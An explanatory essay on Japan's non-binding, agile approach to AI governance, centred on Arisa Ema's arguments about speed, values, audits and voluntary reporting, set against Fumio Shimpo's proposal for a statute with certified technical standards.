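# Arisa Ema on Japan's Soft-Law and Agile Approach to AI Governance

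## What are Japan's AI guidelines, and what part has Arisa Ema played in them?

Japan governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through guidelines that carry no penalties for companies that ignore them. The central text is the AI Guidelines for Business, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) first issued in April 2024 and have revised three times, most recently in March 2026. It covers organisations that build, supply or use AI in their work, from model developers to town halls, and mostly lets them decide how to follow it. The AI Promotion Act, a 2025 framework law that also contains no penalties, now supplements the guidelines.

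Arisa Ema is one of the academics who sat on the committees behind these documents. Her field is science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other, and she wrote her doctoral thesis on public attitudes to surveillance technologies. According to her page, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*, she has been an associate professor at Tokyo College, part of the University of Tokyo, since November 2023 and a visiting researcher at the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project since 2017.

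Ema's committee seats follow the history of the guidelines quite closely. Her earlier CV lists her on an MIC conference on AI networks in 2016 and on the ministry's AI governance study group from 2018. Also in 2018, she joined the Cabinet Office's Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which released the principles underlying the present guidelines a year later. In 2023 she joined METI's study group on the business guidelines, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and the AI Strategy Council, which advises the Japanese government. She still listed the AI Strategy Council seat in her slides *人工知能（AI）と私たちの社会* (2025) ("AI and Our Society"), along with advisory work for Tokyo, Kobe and the education ministry. Her CV lists no post at Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024 to work on standards and methods for evaluating AI safety.

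Ema's committee membership is not enough to attribute any particular clause of the business guidelines to her. About 100 experts gave opinions on the guidelines, and the published minutes of the AI Strategy Council do not name speakers.

The AI Guidelines for Business are what lawyers, and the ministries themselves, call soft law. The term covers guidelines, standards and codes that set expectations without legal penalties for ignoring them. Hard law means statutes and regulations that create duties a court or regulator can enforce, such as Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information. A company that trains a model on customer records can ignore the ministries' advice on fairness and face no sanction for that, but it must still comply with the Act.

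### The agile governance cycle

The guidelines follow a method called agile governance, which METI developed for digital technology in general before applying it to AI. METI (2022) gave the fullest account in a report by its study group on new governance models. Under the traditional model, the government divides the economy into industries, imposes uniform and detailed duties on each, supervises, and punishes breaches. The study group thought this model was failing because detailed duties go out of date almost as soon as officials write them, it is hard to tell who should be held responsible when several systems interact to cause an accident, and companies now know far more than the ministries that regulate them.

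Under METI's alternative, companies help design rules as well as follow them, the government brings the parties together and supplies incentives, and citizens help judge the results. Each group runs the same cycle at its own level. Suppose, for example, that a company sells software that reads job applications and scores the candidates. Such software can discriminate. In her 2025 slides, Ema cited a hiring system that its makers abandoned and that had marked applicants down for words associated with women.

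The company begins by analysing conditions and risks. It lists everyone the product affects (applicants, employers, the developer of the underlying model, perhaps an insurer), then the likely benefits and harms. Employers save time, but applicants may face discrimination or have their personal data leaked.

Next, our company sets its goals. METI puts shared goals at the start of the cycle, where a traditional statute would put detailed rules, and expects each organisation to decide how to balance goals that conflict. The company decides that scores for equally qualified men and women must not differ by more than a margin it publishes, and that a person must read every application before an employer rejects it.

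The company then designs the system, a word METI uses broadly to cover technology, rules and organisation. The engineers remove names and photographs and log every score. The lawyers make the human reading a term of the contract with employers. Management puts one named person in charge and sets up a complaints desk.

Once the product is in use, the company monitors it, tells outsiders what its goals are and how well it is meeting them, and offers a remedy to people it has harmed. METI lists three routes to a remedy: the company's own complaints procedure, a neutral mediator, and the courts.

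The next step is evaluation, which METI wants outsiders to take part in. After six months, an auditor might find that the software gives low scores to people with career gaps, most of whom are women. The goal is still sound but the system has failed to meet it, so the engineers would retrain the model, put it back into use and test it again. This is the inner loop of the cycle, and METI concedes that it is roughly the plan-do-check-act routine long familiar from quality management.

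Agile governance adds the outer loop. A year later, employers ask for a version that interviews candidates by voice. The software still meets both goals, but a stammer or a regional accent could now lower a score, and neither goal covers that. The company has to go back to the risk analysis and rewrite the goals. A change in the law starts the same loop. METI adds that real organisations will move back and forth between the steps rather than follow them in order.

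Agile governance, as METI's report describes it, can include binding law as well as soft law. In one arrangement the study group describes, a statute sets the level of safety that companies must reach and lets them choose the method. For something as dangerous as a nuclear power station, the group accepts that the law may specify the details too. One of its working examples is a statute that has, since 2021, required the largest digital platforms to file a yearly report with a self-assessment, which the economy minister reviews in public.

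The group also sketched a system of sanctions. Companies would be criminally liable for accidents, even without proof of fault. Prosecutors would hold off as long as a company shared information, helped the investigation and either compensated victims or improved its product, depending on whether it could have foreseen the risk. A company that refused would face heavy fines and could lose its certification. The AI Guidelines for Business adopt the cycle but none of these measures.

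### From three guidelines to one

METI first applied the approach to AI in the METI Governance Guidelines, whose version 1.1 dates from January 2022. Japan already had AI principles by then, but companies lacked an explanation of how to act on them. METI therefore set action goals for companies and gave hypothetical examples of how a company might meet them. Like the principles, the guidelines were not binding.

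METI's guidelines were also one of three sets. MIC had published its AI R&D Guidelines, for people developing AI systems, in July 2017, and had separate AI Utilization Guidelines for people using them. In April 2024 the ministries merged all three into the AI Guidelines for Business. According to MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026), the principles and the advice for each kind of business draw on the MIC documents, while the governance chapter takes its structure from METI's. The merged guidelines are based on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI of March 2019, from the council on which Ema sat. Their list of aims begins with the three values in that document, which are dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability.

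The main text of MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) covers the why and the what. A longer appendix covers the how, with a checklist, a worksheet and imaginary cases that span several companies. The governance chapter condenses the cycle into five steps. Near the beginning, it includes the decision whether to develop, provide or use the AI system at all, which METI's general report left implicit.

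Ten common principles apply to everyone. Each business should act on seven of them itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. The other three are matters for business and society together: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation.

The detail under these principles is more informative than their names, which could appear in almost any AI ethics document. Under the first principle, businesses should not build or use AI to manipulate people's decisions or emotions. On fairness, the ministries accept that some bias is unavoidable and ask businesses to decide whether the remaining bias is tolerable. Transparency does not necessarily require disclosing source code or algorithms. Accountability means taking actual and legal responsibility, including by naming a responsible person and setting out each party's responsibilities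 in contracts.

How much a business should do under the guidelines depends on risk, which the ministries define as the impact of a harm together with its probability. They also take the business's resources into account, so a small firm with a low-risk product can reasonably do much less than a bank.

### Developers, providers and business users

The more specific advice depends on a business's role. A developer builds AI models and systems, a provider puts them into products or services, and a business user applies them in its own work. One company can have two or all three roles. In the hypothetical hiring case, the firm that trained the language model is the developer, the software company is the provider, and the employer is the business user.

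MIC and METI ask developers to do the most technical work. Developers should collect training data lawfully, use representative data sets and check the result for unfair bias. They should set requirements for how a system performs in both expected and unexpected conditions, and keep records that would help explain an accident. They should also share the foreseeable risks, the range of uses they consider safe and the reasons for each update. Their documentation should be good enough for a third party to check, though they need not publish all of it.

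The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in 2023, adds a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. The code covers testing whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, assist offensive hacking, or copy themselves. The ministries encourage these developers to consult the code and expect those who follow it to join the voluntary HAIP reporting framework.

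Much of a provider's work is passing information between developers and customers. A provider should keep to the uses the developer intended and check whether its customers' circumstances differ from what the developer assumed. It should monitor the system's inputs and outputs for bias and, where needed, press the developer to re-examine the model. It should also tell customers that a product contains AI, what the product cannot do, and what has gone wrong.

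For its part, the employer should use the system as the provider intended, give it accurate and fair data, keep out personal data that does not belong there, and take responsibility for acting on the output. Under a passage that closely fits the hiring case, a business that uses AI output to help evaluate a person should notify that person, have a human make the judgment, guard against people's tendency to defer to AI, and give an explanation if the person asks.

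The applicant has no role in the scheme. MIC and METI class people who use AI privately, or are affected by it without using it, as "non-business users". The guidelines are not addressed to them or to outside suppliers of data. Businesses in the three roles are supposed to look after the applicant's interests. If they do not, the applicant cannot enforce the guidelines and must base any claim on some other law.

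The wording is consistent with this, as most of the advice takes the form "it is important that" or "is expected to". The consequence the ministries describe for doing too little is commercial. If society judges a company's efforts inadequate, the company may lose business opportunities and find it difficult to maintain its value.

### What the later versions changed

MIC and METI call the text a living document and have kept revising it, but they have retained the three roles and ten principles throughout.

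| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 April 2024 |
| 1.01 | 22 November 2024 |
| 1.1 | 28 March 2025 |
| 1.2 | 31 March 2026 |

Version 1.1 updated the advice on developing, providing and using AI, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). Another firm, Oh-Ebashi (2026), says version 1.2 expands on recent technology and business practice. This is clearest in the definitions, which now cover systems that act as well as systems that answer. An AI agent is one that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal", and even a modest degree of autonomy is enough. Physical AI takes in information through sensors, plans how to reach a goal humans have set, and carries out the plan without human intervention. A warehouse robot that plans its own route would presumably count as physical AI.

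Such systems are somewhat hard to fit into the three roles, since a single product may combine several companies' models and tools. The ministries acknowledge in version 1.2 that roles may shift along the chain as AI architectures diversify. Their answer is to ask the companies concerned to work together on quality and to keep the discussion going.

The new version also reflects the AI Promotion Act. Under Article 13 of the Act, the government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted a separate guideline in December 2025 on the appropriate development and use of AI. This guideline is for everyone involved with AI, not only businesses, and it also relies on voluntary effort. Companies in Japan now have two general AI guidelines to read, but the AI Guidelines for Business is still the one with advice for their particular role. The software vendor TIMEWELL (2026) notes in its guide to the changes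 that METI's website presents version 1.2 as the current text.

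## Why does Ema think non-binding rules suit AI?

Ema set out her reasons most fully in March 2023, a year before the AI Guidelines for Business appeared, in the working paper *AIガバナンスの課題と展望* ("Challenges and Prospects of AI Governance"). The paper surveys several open problems and argues explicitly for non-binding rules in only a few sentences, where it discusses how the habits of software developers clash with those of fields like medicine. That argument depends on three premises about speed. A separate argument about values runs through the rest of the paper.

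### Three premises about speed

Ema starts from the idea that information technology is in "permanent beta", meaning that developers release a test version and keep updating it for as long as people use it, as they do with phone apps. Machine learning models also need updating because the data they depend on go out of date. A model that predicts what people will buy works better if engineers retrain it each season. Disaster forecasts need the latest information, and when COVID-19 arrived, older data on shopping, travel and energy use were no longer useful for prediction.

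Ema sees risks in updating AI systems too quickly. If a system updates almost in real time, nobody has time to check the data, and a run of one-sided data can skew the results. The model may also overfit, matching its training data so closely that it fails on new cases. Still, she concludes that an AI system designed to keep learning has no final version, and that people must accept a continuing cycle of feedback and correction.

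Ema's next premise, that statutes take a long time to make, comes from METI. She summarises the ministry's 2021 report on agile governance, which proposed using standards and guidelines alongside slow-moving statutes, and testing new technology in regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). She concludes from these proposals that rules, like technology, need to be agile.

Ema does not explain why lawmaking is slow, but the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa offered an explanation to a study group of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) in February 2022. According to JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #6* (2022), Yanagawa, like METI's study group, pointed to companies' better knowledge. He added that Japan puts each change in the law through many steps because a change can affect the whole of society. As a remedy, he suggested letting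 companies take the lead in writing guidelines.

Ema's third premise is meant to rule out faster legislation as an alternative. She considers laws and standards that change quickly to be unrealistic, because everyone subject to them has to respond to each change. Take the company from the earlier example, which sells software for scoring job applicants. If parliament revised the permitted margin between men's and women's scores every few months, the company would have to keep retraining its model and rewriting its contracts, and it would break the law whenever it fell behind.

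Ema calls non-binding frameworks and tools "one solution" for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Her examples include Singapore's governance framework and testing toolkit, the Canadian government's impact assessment tool, and the METI Governance Guidelines. She does not claim that soft law is the only solution or that AI needs no statutes.

The third premise is the most interesting of the three, and I think the weakest link.

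Ema applies this premise to standards as well as laws, and many standards are voluntary. MIC and METI have issued four versions of the business guidelines in two years, and a company that takes them seriously has to read each one and adjust. Because the guidelines are non-binding, there is no penalty for falling behind, but much of the work remains. The premise therefore supports soft law most clearly when companies feel free to follow it late or in part, but soft law also protects people least under those conditions.

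A statute can also stay the same while the detailed rules under it change. Fumio Shimpo, a professor at Keio University, proposes this in *AI規正論* ("On Regulating AI"). Shimpo would put the legal basis in a statute, set up a commission, and have AI systems assessed against technical standards that companies would in practice have to meet before selling a product. The aim is to stop experimenting endlessly with soft law that relies on goodwill, while avoiding the outright bans that many people in Japan oppose. Ema's worry about fast-changing standards would apply to the technical standards, but much less to the statute, which would seldom need to change. Her paper does not discuss such a design.

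A Japanese cabinet plan of July 2026 promises "active and constant" review of the country's AI rules, including the AI Promotion Act, according to One Asia Lawyers Group (2026). Japan may soon learn from this how workable a frequently revised law is. The test will be limited, because the Act has no penalties and revising it puts little burden on companies.

### Values that nobody can impose

Ema's other reason for thinking non-binding rules suit AI is that AI governance is a debate about values. Researchers who compared the many sets of AI principles found that the principles converge on a few values, such as transparency, fairness and privacy. They also found that the ethical debate was less advanced in Africa and Central Asia than in the West. Some people in the Global South object to principles that rest only on Western norms. Ema gives the example of an African speaker at a webinar her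 institute held in March 2023, who pointed out that Western norms stress individual autonomy, whereas in African cultures a community, perhaps through its chief, may decide about a marriage, a business or a medical treatment.

Ema concludes that no country or organisation can impose its standards on others, whether politically, technically or socially. The paper ends with an example of how people reach consensus, which she wanted to put on record. Her project interviewed nearly 40 experts and then gathered about 30 people for a two-day workshop to write recommendations for the 2023 G7 summit. After the participants had agreed on the substance, the words "as far as possible" were added during the final drafting, once in the basic policies and once in the list of activities for international cooperation.

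This is a good argument against one country writing the rules for everyone, but a weaker one against a country imposing binding rules on companies that operate on its own territory, because parliaments often legislate on contested values. For example, Japanese law already forbids employers to discriminate between men and women, as the government's AI Strategy Team pointed out in its May 2024 paper *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* ("On the Approach to AI Regulation").

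Ema uses the point about values mainly to argue for ongoing discussion among many groups and for arrangements that work across borders. In her research statement for Tokyo College, she says that people should first consider "what kind of society we want to live in". Although Ema does not say so explicitly, soft law suits that kind of discussion in one respect, because ministries can reopen a guideline more easily than a statute.

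### Medicine, transport and infrastructure

Ema sees an important limit to permanent beta. Software developers expect some faults and plan to repair them after release, but in fields with what she calls a safety culture, even small faults are unacceptable. For example, drugs go through repeated trials before patients can have them, and self-driving cars spent years in restricted areas before they reached public roads.

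She thinks this cautious culture is especially strong in Japan, citing the Japanese saying about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. Such caution may be part of the reason Japanese manufacturers win on technology but lose in business, though it is also why people trust some technologies at all. As AI spreads into hospitals and vehicles, companies used to keeping products in permanent beta have to work with companies that want safe, steady products. Users' trust will depend on which of the two cultures they think a product belongs to. Ema asks developers to respect each field's customs and values, but does not say whether the rules there should be binding.

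Her argument for agility does not apply as well to these fields. Software that helps doctors read scans, for example, may still need retraining as scanners and patients change. But the retrained model is not quite the product tested in the trials, and a fault found after release may already have killed a patient.

Slow lawmaking also matters less because much of the necessary law already exists. According to the AI Strategy Team's paper, a particularly high-risk medical device can't be sold in Japan until the health minister has approved it based on evidence such as clinical trial data. The basic approach is the same whether or not the device uses AI, and the doctor remains responsible for the final decision. Self-driving cars also need authorisation. Examiners check them against safety standards, assuming that the automated system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for.

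These laws also don't have to change every time an engineer updates a model, since they mostly concern how safe a product must be and what evidence its maker must produce. Binding law can also allow new technology. The Road Traffic Act, for example, now permits self-driving cars at Level 4, the second-highest level of automation, under certain conditions (Yoshinaga, 2025, *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*). Someone at the JDLA meeting commented that rules for technologies that can affect human life, such as self-driving cars, need thorough study before anyone puts them into practice.

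Guidelines still have a supporting role where a mistake can kill someone. For instance, METI and other bodies have published a guideline on assessing the reliability of AI used for safety in industrial plants. But Ema's premises about speed give little reason to replace prior approval with voluntary rules in such settings, and she never suggests doing so.

### The government's own reasons

The AI Strategy Team's paper lists three difficulties in putting AI principles into practice in Japan. The country needs AI to make up for a shrinking workforce, legislation lags behind the technology, and detailed legal duties could hold back innovation. On the value of soft law, the team adds that hard law cannot properly discipline companies when technology moves this quickly. It attributes the case for agile governance to unnamed businesses and academics.

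Ema shares the officials' concern about the time lag but takes it further. They suggest that if the government regulates, it should build flexibility into the law. She claims that people cannot keep up with fast-changing laws, which is an objection to some versions of that idea.

Ema observes that organisations everywhere want to promote innovation while minimising risk, but she does not argue for soft law because binding duties would stifle innovation. Her argument does not involve Japan's labour shortage either. In a 2020 interview with APF Canada, a foundation that works on Canada's relations with Asia, she said that interest in AI focused more on economic innovation in Japan than in Western countries. She thought the focus on inclusion and sustainability was "still weak", even though both are among the basic values in the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.

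The officials also see an advantage in hard law, which can reassure people and so encourage them to use AI. But it costs companies money, may make them timid, and is difficult to enforce against developers abroad. For the most powerful models, the team considers a mixed system called co-regulation, in which a law would set the basic duties and a body such as the AI Safety Institute would work out the details with companies.

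The need for new rules on AI in use depends largely on whether the AI informs human judgment or replaces it. In 2024, some employers were using AI to screen video interviews, but a person checked every rejection, so the government was not considering new rules. The team wrote that the government would need to consider them if AI came to replace human judgment.

On 24 November 2026, a government panel met for the first time to discuss which licensed professional work AI may do and who is responsible for contracts that AI agents make. It plans to settle a basic approach to regulation by the end of the year, according to the news site 日本時事新聞. Ema had already written in 2023 that AI which acts on its own carries different risks from AI which supports a human decision. But she was discussing human oversight, and did not say that autonomous systems call for binding law.

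### Is it a matter of culture?

Other writers think soft law suits Japan as much as it suits AI. Tagui Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Japanese people worry less than Westerners about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that might threaten humanity's survival. Ichikawa cites researchers who trace the difference to religion and popular culture, and says that as a result Japan has hardly discussed strong, precautionary rules for all sectors. Ichikawa also thinks the Japanese legal system makes such rules hard to enact, and that most businesses follow government norms by custom.

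Attitudes to AGI can't explain much of the contrast with Europe. The AI Strategy Team described the EU's law, then still a bill, as aimed mainly at rights violations and discrimination, which Ichikawa would class as ordinary social risks. People in Japan also don't seem opposed to strict rules as such. Ryo Ogawa (2024), a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo, interviewed companies and surveyed citizens, and found both groups broadly accepted regulation that gets stricter as risk increases.

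Yoshinaga, who teaches at Keio University, puts more weight on relations between government and industry. Companies tend to follow guidelines because they fear that refusing would damage their reputation, lose them government support, or lead to stricter regulation. Leading companies also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result. Yoshinaga connects Japan's approach with *wa*, or harmony, but several of these pressures are ordinary incentives that could work in other countries. The threat of stricter regulation works only if companies believe the government might carry it out.

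Neither Ichikawa nor Yoshinaga gives figures for compliance. If Yoshinaga is right that companies comply almost as though the guidelines were binding, each revision would burden them much as a change in the law would, which is awkward for Ema's argument.

Ema's view is closest to Yoshinaga's on reputation. She writes that Sony published AI principles in 2018, and Fujitsu, NEC and NTT Data followed in 2019, because companies feared that society would otherwise not accept their products. But she says the same concern led companies abroad to adopt principles, so she does not treat it as peculiarly Japanese. She does not cite harmony or a lack of fear about AGI as reasons.

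In the 2020 interview, Ema said that Japanese animation and comics, which often treat robots as part of society, had led to distinctive discussions of AI, but she did not connect this with a preference for soft law. The national habit of caution she describes in the working paper, tapping the bridge before crossing, would if anything favour checks before release.

Ema does not appear to have changed her position since 2023, though her later public work gives only indirect evidence. In January 2025 she moderated a webinar on how Japanese companies should prepare for the EU AI Act, with speakers from MIC, the telecoms company NTT and the AI Safety Institute, according to 東京カレッジ's *ブリュッセル効果への対応* (2025) ("Responding to the Brussels Effect"). Moderating a discussion about complying with a binding law does not mean she endorses it. The working paper remains the fullest statement of why she thinks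 non-binding rules suit AI.

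## Where does Ema see the limits of voluntary rules?

In the same 2023 working paper where she argues that non-binding frameworks suit a fast-changing technology, Ema describes the problems they create for companies. There are so many frameworks that companies are unsure which to build on. The frameworks may also overlap with industry-specific rules and with companies' own management systems. A maker of software that reads medical scans, for example, might have to document the same risk once for the health ministry and again for an AI checklist.

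Japan's industrial structure makes this worse. Many Japanese companies sell to other companies, so an AI service often involves a long chain of model developers, service providers and vendors. If each customer asks for a different governance method, and what a vendor does under one does not count towards another, the vendor has to repeat the work. The company in the hiring example might fill in one checklist for a bank and another for a railway for the same model. Ema thinks this burden could hold back the use of AI.

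Voluntary rules also burden companies unevenly. A full governance structure includes internal auditors to check safety and data bias, and a desk to deal with problems. Large companies can afford these more easily than start-ups, which are short of people and money. Governments may put start-ups at a further disadvantage if they buy only from companies that have AI principles. In a footnote, Ema calls this ironic, because the principles share a vision of a diverse and inclusive society.

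Ema also says a company might pass off a product containing AI as an existing product with slightly better performance if announcing the AI meant a slower review or inspection. Another company, she says, might ignore the values in the AI principles and offer a cheaper service. She gives no example of either.

The two kinds of evasion have different causes. Any rule that treats AI products more strictly than others gives companies a reason to deny using AI. Compulsory inspections would strengthen that reason, although a statute could also punish false denials. Undercutting is more specific to voluntary rules, because a company that pays for bias testing has to compete with one that doesn't, and no regulator requires both to test.

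Ema does not separate the two. She proposes interoperability as the answer to the whole list, so that governance methods and tools work together throughout an AI system's life. This would help the vendor who fills in several checklists, but it would do little about a competitor who ignores them.

### Who writes the principles

In her slides on moving from AI principles to practice, Ema gives two sets of figures for the share of men and women on committees that write such principles. One is 56.9% men and 42.1% women, which adds up to 99%, and the other is 86.2% men and 13.8% women. The text of the slides does not identify which committees the figures describe, so they point to a large imbalance on some committees but cannot support a claim about a particular country or ministry.

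Committee membership arguably matters more for a guideline than for a statute. A bill needs a vote in an elected parliament, where people who did not draft it can object. A ministry can issue a guideline without that vote, so parliament has no such chance to catch a problem the committee overlooked, such as software that gives low scores to people with career gaps.

In the same slides, Ema places guidelines within a wider "ecosystem". She makes public bodies responsible for both hard and soft law, accident investigations and a whistleblower system, and she assigns standards, insurance and audits to industry associations and other private bodies. Ema and several co-authors have examined audits more closely than the other items.

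### Audits as a remedy

Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) begin *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* by reporting others' argument that voluntary principles do not deal with risk well enough. Their report came out of a University of Tokyo study group that had met about once a month since June 2022. Three of its six authors were from Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, an auditing firm that could presumably expect to sell such audits.

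The group describes an AI audit as a test of particular claims about fairness, transparency, safety, security or privacy. For fairness, the auditor checks whether the output contains inappropriate bias, once everyone has agreed what fairness means. For privacy, the auditor checks, among other things, whether people can get a mistaken assessment of themselves corrected promptly.

The group considers software that makes hiring decisions from applications and recorded interviews. An auditor would examine the trained model, its design documents, the personnel records behind it and the servers it runs on. The audit could also cover the cameras that recorded the interviews and whether applicants know that software is evaluating them.

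An auditor of the organisation would look at how people manage the software. The auditor would check whether management has an AI policy and trains staff, whether someone in the personnel department takes over when the software cannot decide, and whether the engineers release only versions that meet the accuracy threshold.

A company could pass the second audit and still sell a biased model. Ema and colleagues warn of an "expectation gap" in which auditors may find a model too hard to assess and vouch only for the company's procedures, while the public expects a guarantee that the AI is safe and always right.

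Internal and external auditors would both take part. A company's internal audit department, which is independent of the people who build and manage the system, can start as early as the planning stage. External auditors mostly start after development, but the group thinks they may also need to ask whether the company should have built the system at all. Teams would do the audits, because one person is unlikely to know enough about auditing, machine learning, ethics, law and the client's industry. The teams would need to be free of conflicts of interest, and an outside body would have to accredit and monitor their firms.

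The hiring case also shows why such audits are difficult. An employer can later judge only the people it hired, so it never learns whether those it rejected would have been good. If the model keeps learning, employers may be using a different version from the one the auditor tested. An auditor may also turn down the audit if the fee is too low for the risk of being drawn into a discrimination claim.

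Ema and colleagues make three recommendations:

- **Design a system for AI audits.** This means settling their scope, timing, standards and fees. Very cheap audits would raise doubts about quality, expensive ones would discourage companies from introducing AI, and someone has to decide who pays when an audit covers several companies. The system should allow for audits before release and fit with other countries' standards.
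- **Train auditors.** The group thinks Japan has few people with the right mix of skills, and wants a new qualification for individuals and for auditing organisations.
- **Keep the audits up to date.** Standards and methods should change with the technology, and people should discuss in advance how fast and how often. Generative AI had already raised new questions about copyright, false information and emotional manipulation.

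The recommendations leave open whether anyone would have to undergo an audit. The group says that companies had little reason to pay for one, since no Japanese law required it as of September 2023. Customers who want reassurance could give them a reason, and the group mentions legislation as one way to set up an audit system, but it does not call for compulsory audits. Unless the law requires audits or customers strongly demand them, only careful companies will buy them, which is much the same weakness that voluntary guidelines have. The cost would also be hardest on the start-ups Ema had worried about earlier that year.

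### What companies say about voluntary reporting

Ema's most direct evidence on how a voluntary scheme works comes from the HAIP reporting framework, in which organisations answer 39 questions about how they manage AI risks. The OECD publishes the answers but does not assess their content, so readers mostly have to trust what organisations say about themselves.

Nineteen organisations had taken part by the end of April 2025. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) reports on interviews with 11 of them: seven Japanese companies, Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most of the interviewees had drafted their company's answers. Ema and her colleagues then discussed the findings at a meeting in Tokyo with most of the interviewees, as well as officials and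 academics.

The companies had joined for different reasons. Some wanted recognition from international bodies or hoped to influence regulation at home. Companies that sell to other businesses saw the report as something to show prospective customers. Others were writing for consumers, shareholders and students looking for jobs. Many also said compiling the answers had made departments talk to each other about AI risks, though several Japanese companies found that coordination hard.

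Many interviewees were unsure what some questions meant or how much detail to give. They did not know whether to describe a particular model or the whole company's policies, and those that both build and use AI did not know which role to answer for. One report was about 10 pages long and another about 60. But some interviewees liked the vagueness, because it let more kinds of organisation take part and left room for newer technology such as AI agents.

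The strongest objections were to rankings. When Ema and colleagues showed the Tokyo meeting a set of evaluation criteria with a sample ranking, some participants protested. The authors largely agreed with them, and in their recommendations they ask audit firms, rating agencies and the press to avoid simple scores. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. They call checking the accuracy of the reports a "fundamental prerequisite", but suggest leaving external audits to schemes outside HAIP.

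They advise participating organisations to state at the top of each report whom it is for, and they plan to help with a glossary and writing guidance. They want the OECD and the G7 governments to consider a shorter, less repetitive questionnaire and to make the scheme better known, for instance through a logo, events for investors and a yearly summit in Hiroshima.

All the interviewees worked for companies that had already joined, so the study offers little evidence about why others had not. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review for the Brookings Institution. They collected 110 survey responses, including some from people who knew little about the scheme, and interviewed designers, developers and civil society groups. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

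The reviewers also read every report. By late November 2025 there were 24, only five more than at the end of April. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the reporting organisations had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than 10. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to develop the framework had filed a report. Meta, Mistral and Amazon's cloud business had all helped to develop it but were not among the first 19 to file.

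Bogen and colleagues found most of the answers high-level and difficult to verify. Companies described tests of their models but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly distinguish current practices from plans. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something, not how. Some leading developers had the resources to say more but relied heavily on links to documents they had already published. Smaller companies lacked staff time and often knew too little about their supply chains to answer questions about data.

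The review recommends more structured questions, some quantitative measures, and a clear statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. It also calls for reports that make companies easier to compare, which is close to what participants at the Tokyo meeting feared. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a company with better practices than its rivals gains little reputation from them if outsiders cannot see the difference, though Goodhart's law is a fair reason for caution about a single score. This matters for Japan's guidelines too, because the penalty the ministries have in mind for doing too little is that society will think less of the company, and society needs information to make that judgment.

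### Shimpo's alternative

Fumio Shimpo, the Keio University professor who wants a statute with technical standards under it, doubts that voluntary guidance can reach the companies that most need it. In his 2023 paper, he says that a company follows such guidance if it already cares about the problem, expects to benefit and has staff to spare, and that for other companies the guidelines are just reference material. He quotes the first version of the METI Governance Guidelines, from 2021, in which the ministry acknowledged that companies might have too little incentive to use a non-binding text, and that the text might therefore fall short of its aim.

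Shimpo is also impatient with the claim that regulation would stifle innovation. He thinks Japanese writers tend to confuse regulating a technology with banning it, and to worry about harm to innovations that do not exist. He notes that critics made similar complaints about the personal information bill that became law in 2003. In his view, a lack of rules can itself hold companies back, because some hesitate to launch products that no rule covers.

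His proposal borrows from product safety law. The statute would define which AI systems it covers. If those included hiring software, the company in our example would set up a management system for risk, data and record-keeping that met a new national standard. An official body would examine it. The company would then have to put a mark on the product, as makers of electrical goods in Japan do with the PSE safety mark, before it could sell to employers.

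The official body would be an independent commission, which would also supervise the government's use of AI. Shimpo wants it to handle certification because private schemes can hinder mutual recognition between countries. He says Japan's Privacy Mark never gained recognition under EU data protection law partly because a private organisation runs it. The values in the existing AI principles could go into an annex to the standard, so the years of work on them would not be wasted.

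He is fairly open about the difficulties. International standards were already further along than any Japanese one. The PSE mark applies to electrical products and fits poorly with an online service, and foreign governments might call the scheme a trade barrier. He says less about the problem of cost. A certificate that every seller needs would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones, but a start-up would have to pay for it too, and could not put off the expense as it can with a guideline.

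Shimpo was writing before the AI Promotion Act. The Act partly addresses one of his complaints, because the guideline that the government adopted in December 2025 has a statute behind it. Companies can still ignore the guideline without penalty.

### Do companies obey guidance anyway?

One could reply to Shimpo that Japanese companies treat ministry guidance as binding, whatever its legal status. If so, careless companies are rarer than he thinks, and penalties would add little.

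The most recent support for this comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a draft study of countries and regions without a frontier AI developer. It counts 25 relevant provisions in Japan, none of them in hard law, yet uses Japan to argue that a document's legal form is a poor guide to the behaviour it produces.

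This is weak evidence about companies, because the analysis covered legal and policy documents and did not measure whether anyone complies with them. One of the Japanese documents is the government's guideline for buying AI, and a supplier that wants a government contract has a commercial reason to do what the buyer asks. Ema was worried about the same pressure when she wrote that procurement could shut out companies without AI principles. We can infer little from the guideline about companies that sell only to private customers.

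The mapping by Schwab and colleagues helps explain why good evidence is scarce. The only two Japanese provisions they found on reporting serious AI incidents both concern government purchasing, one applying to the public body and the other to its supplier. If hiring software fails at a private employer, neither provision would reveal the failure.

Other evidence is mixed. Japan supplied more HAIP reports than any other country, which fits the idea that its companies readily join schemes their government supports. But nine organisations is a small number, and the interviews suggest that they had their own reasons for joining. METI's worry about incentives also suggests otherwise, since a ministry that could count on companies to obey would have had less reason to worry. Shimpo agrees that Japanese companies are conscientious about compliance, but he was talking about binding EU rules.

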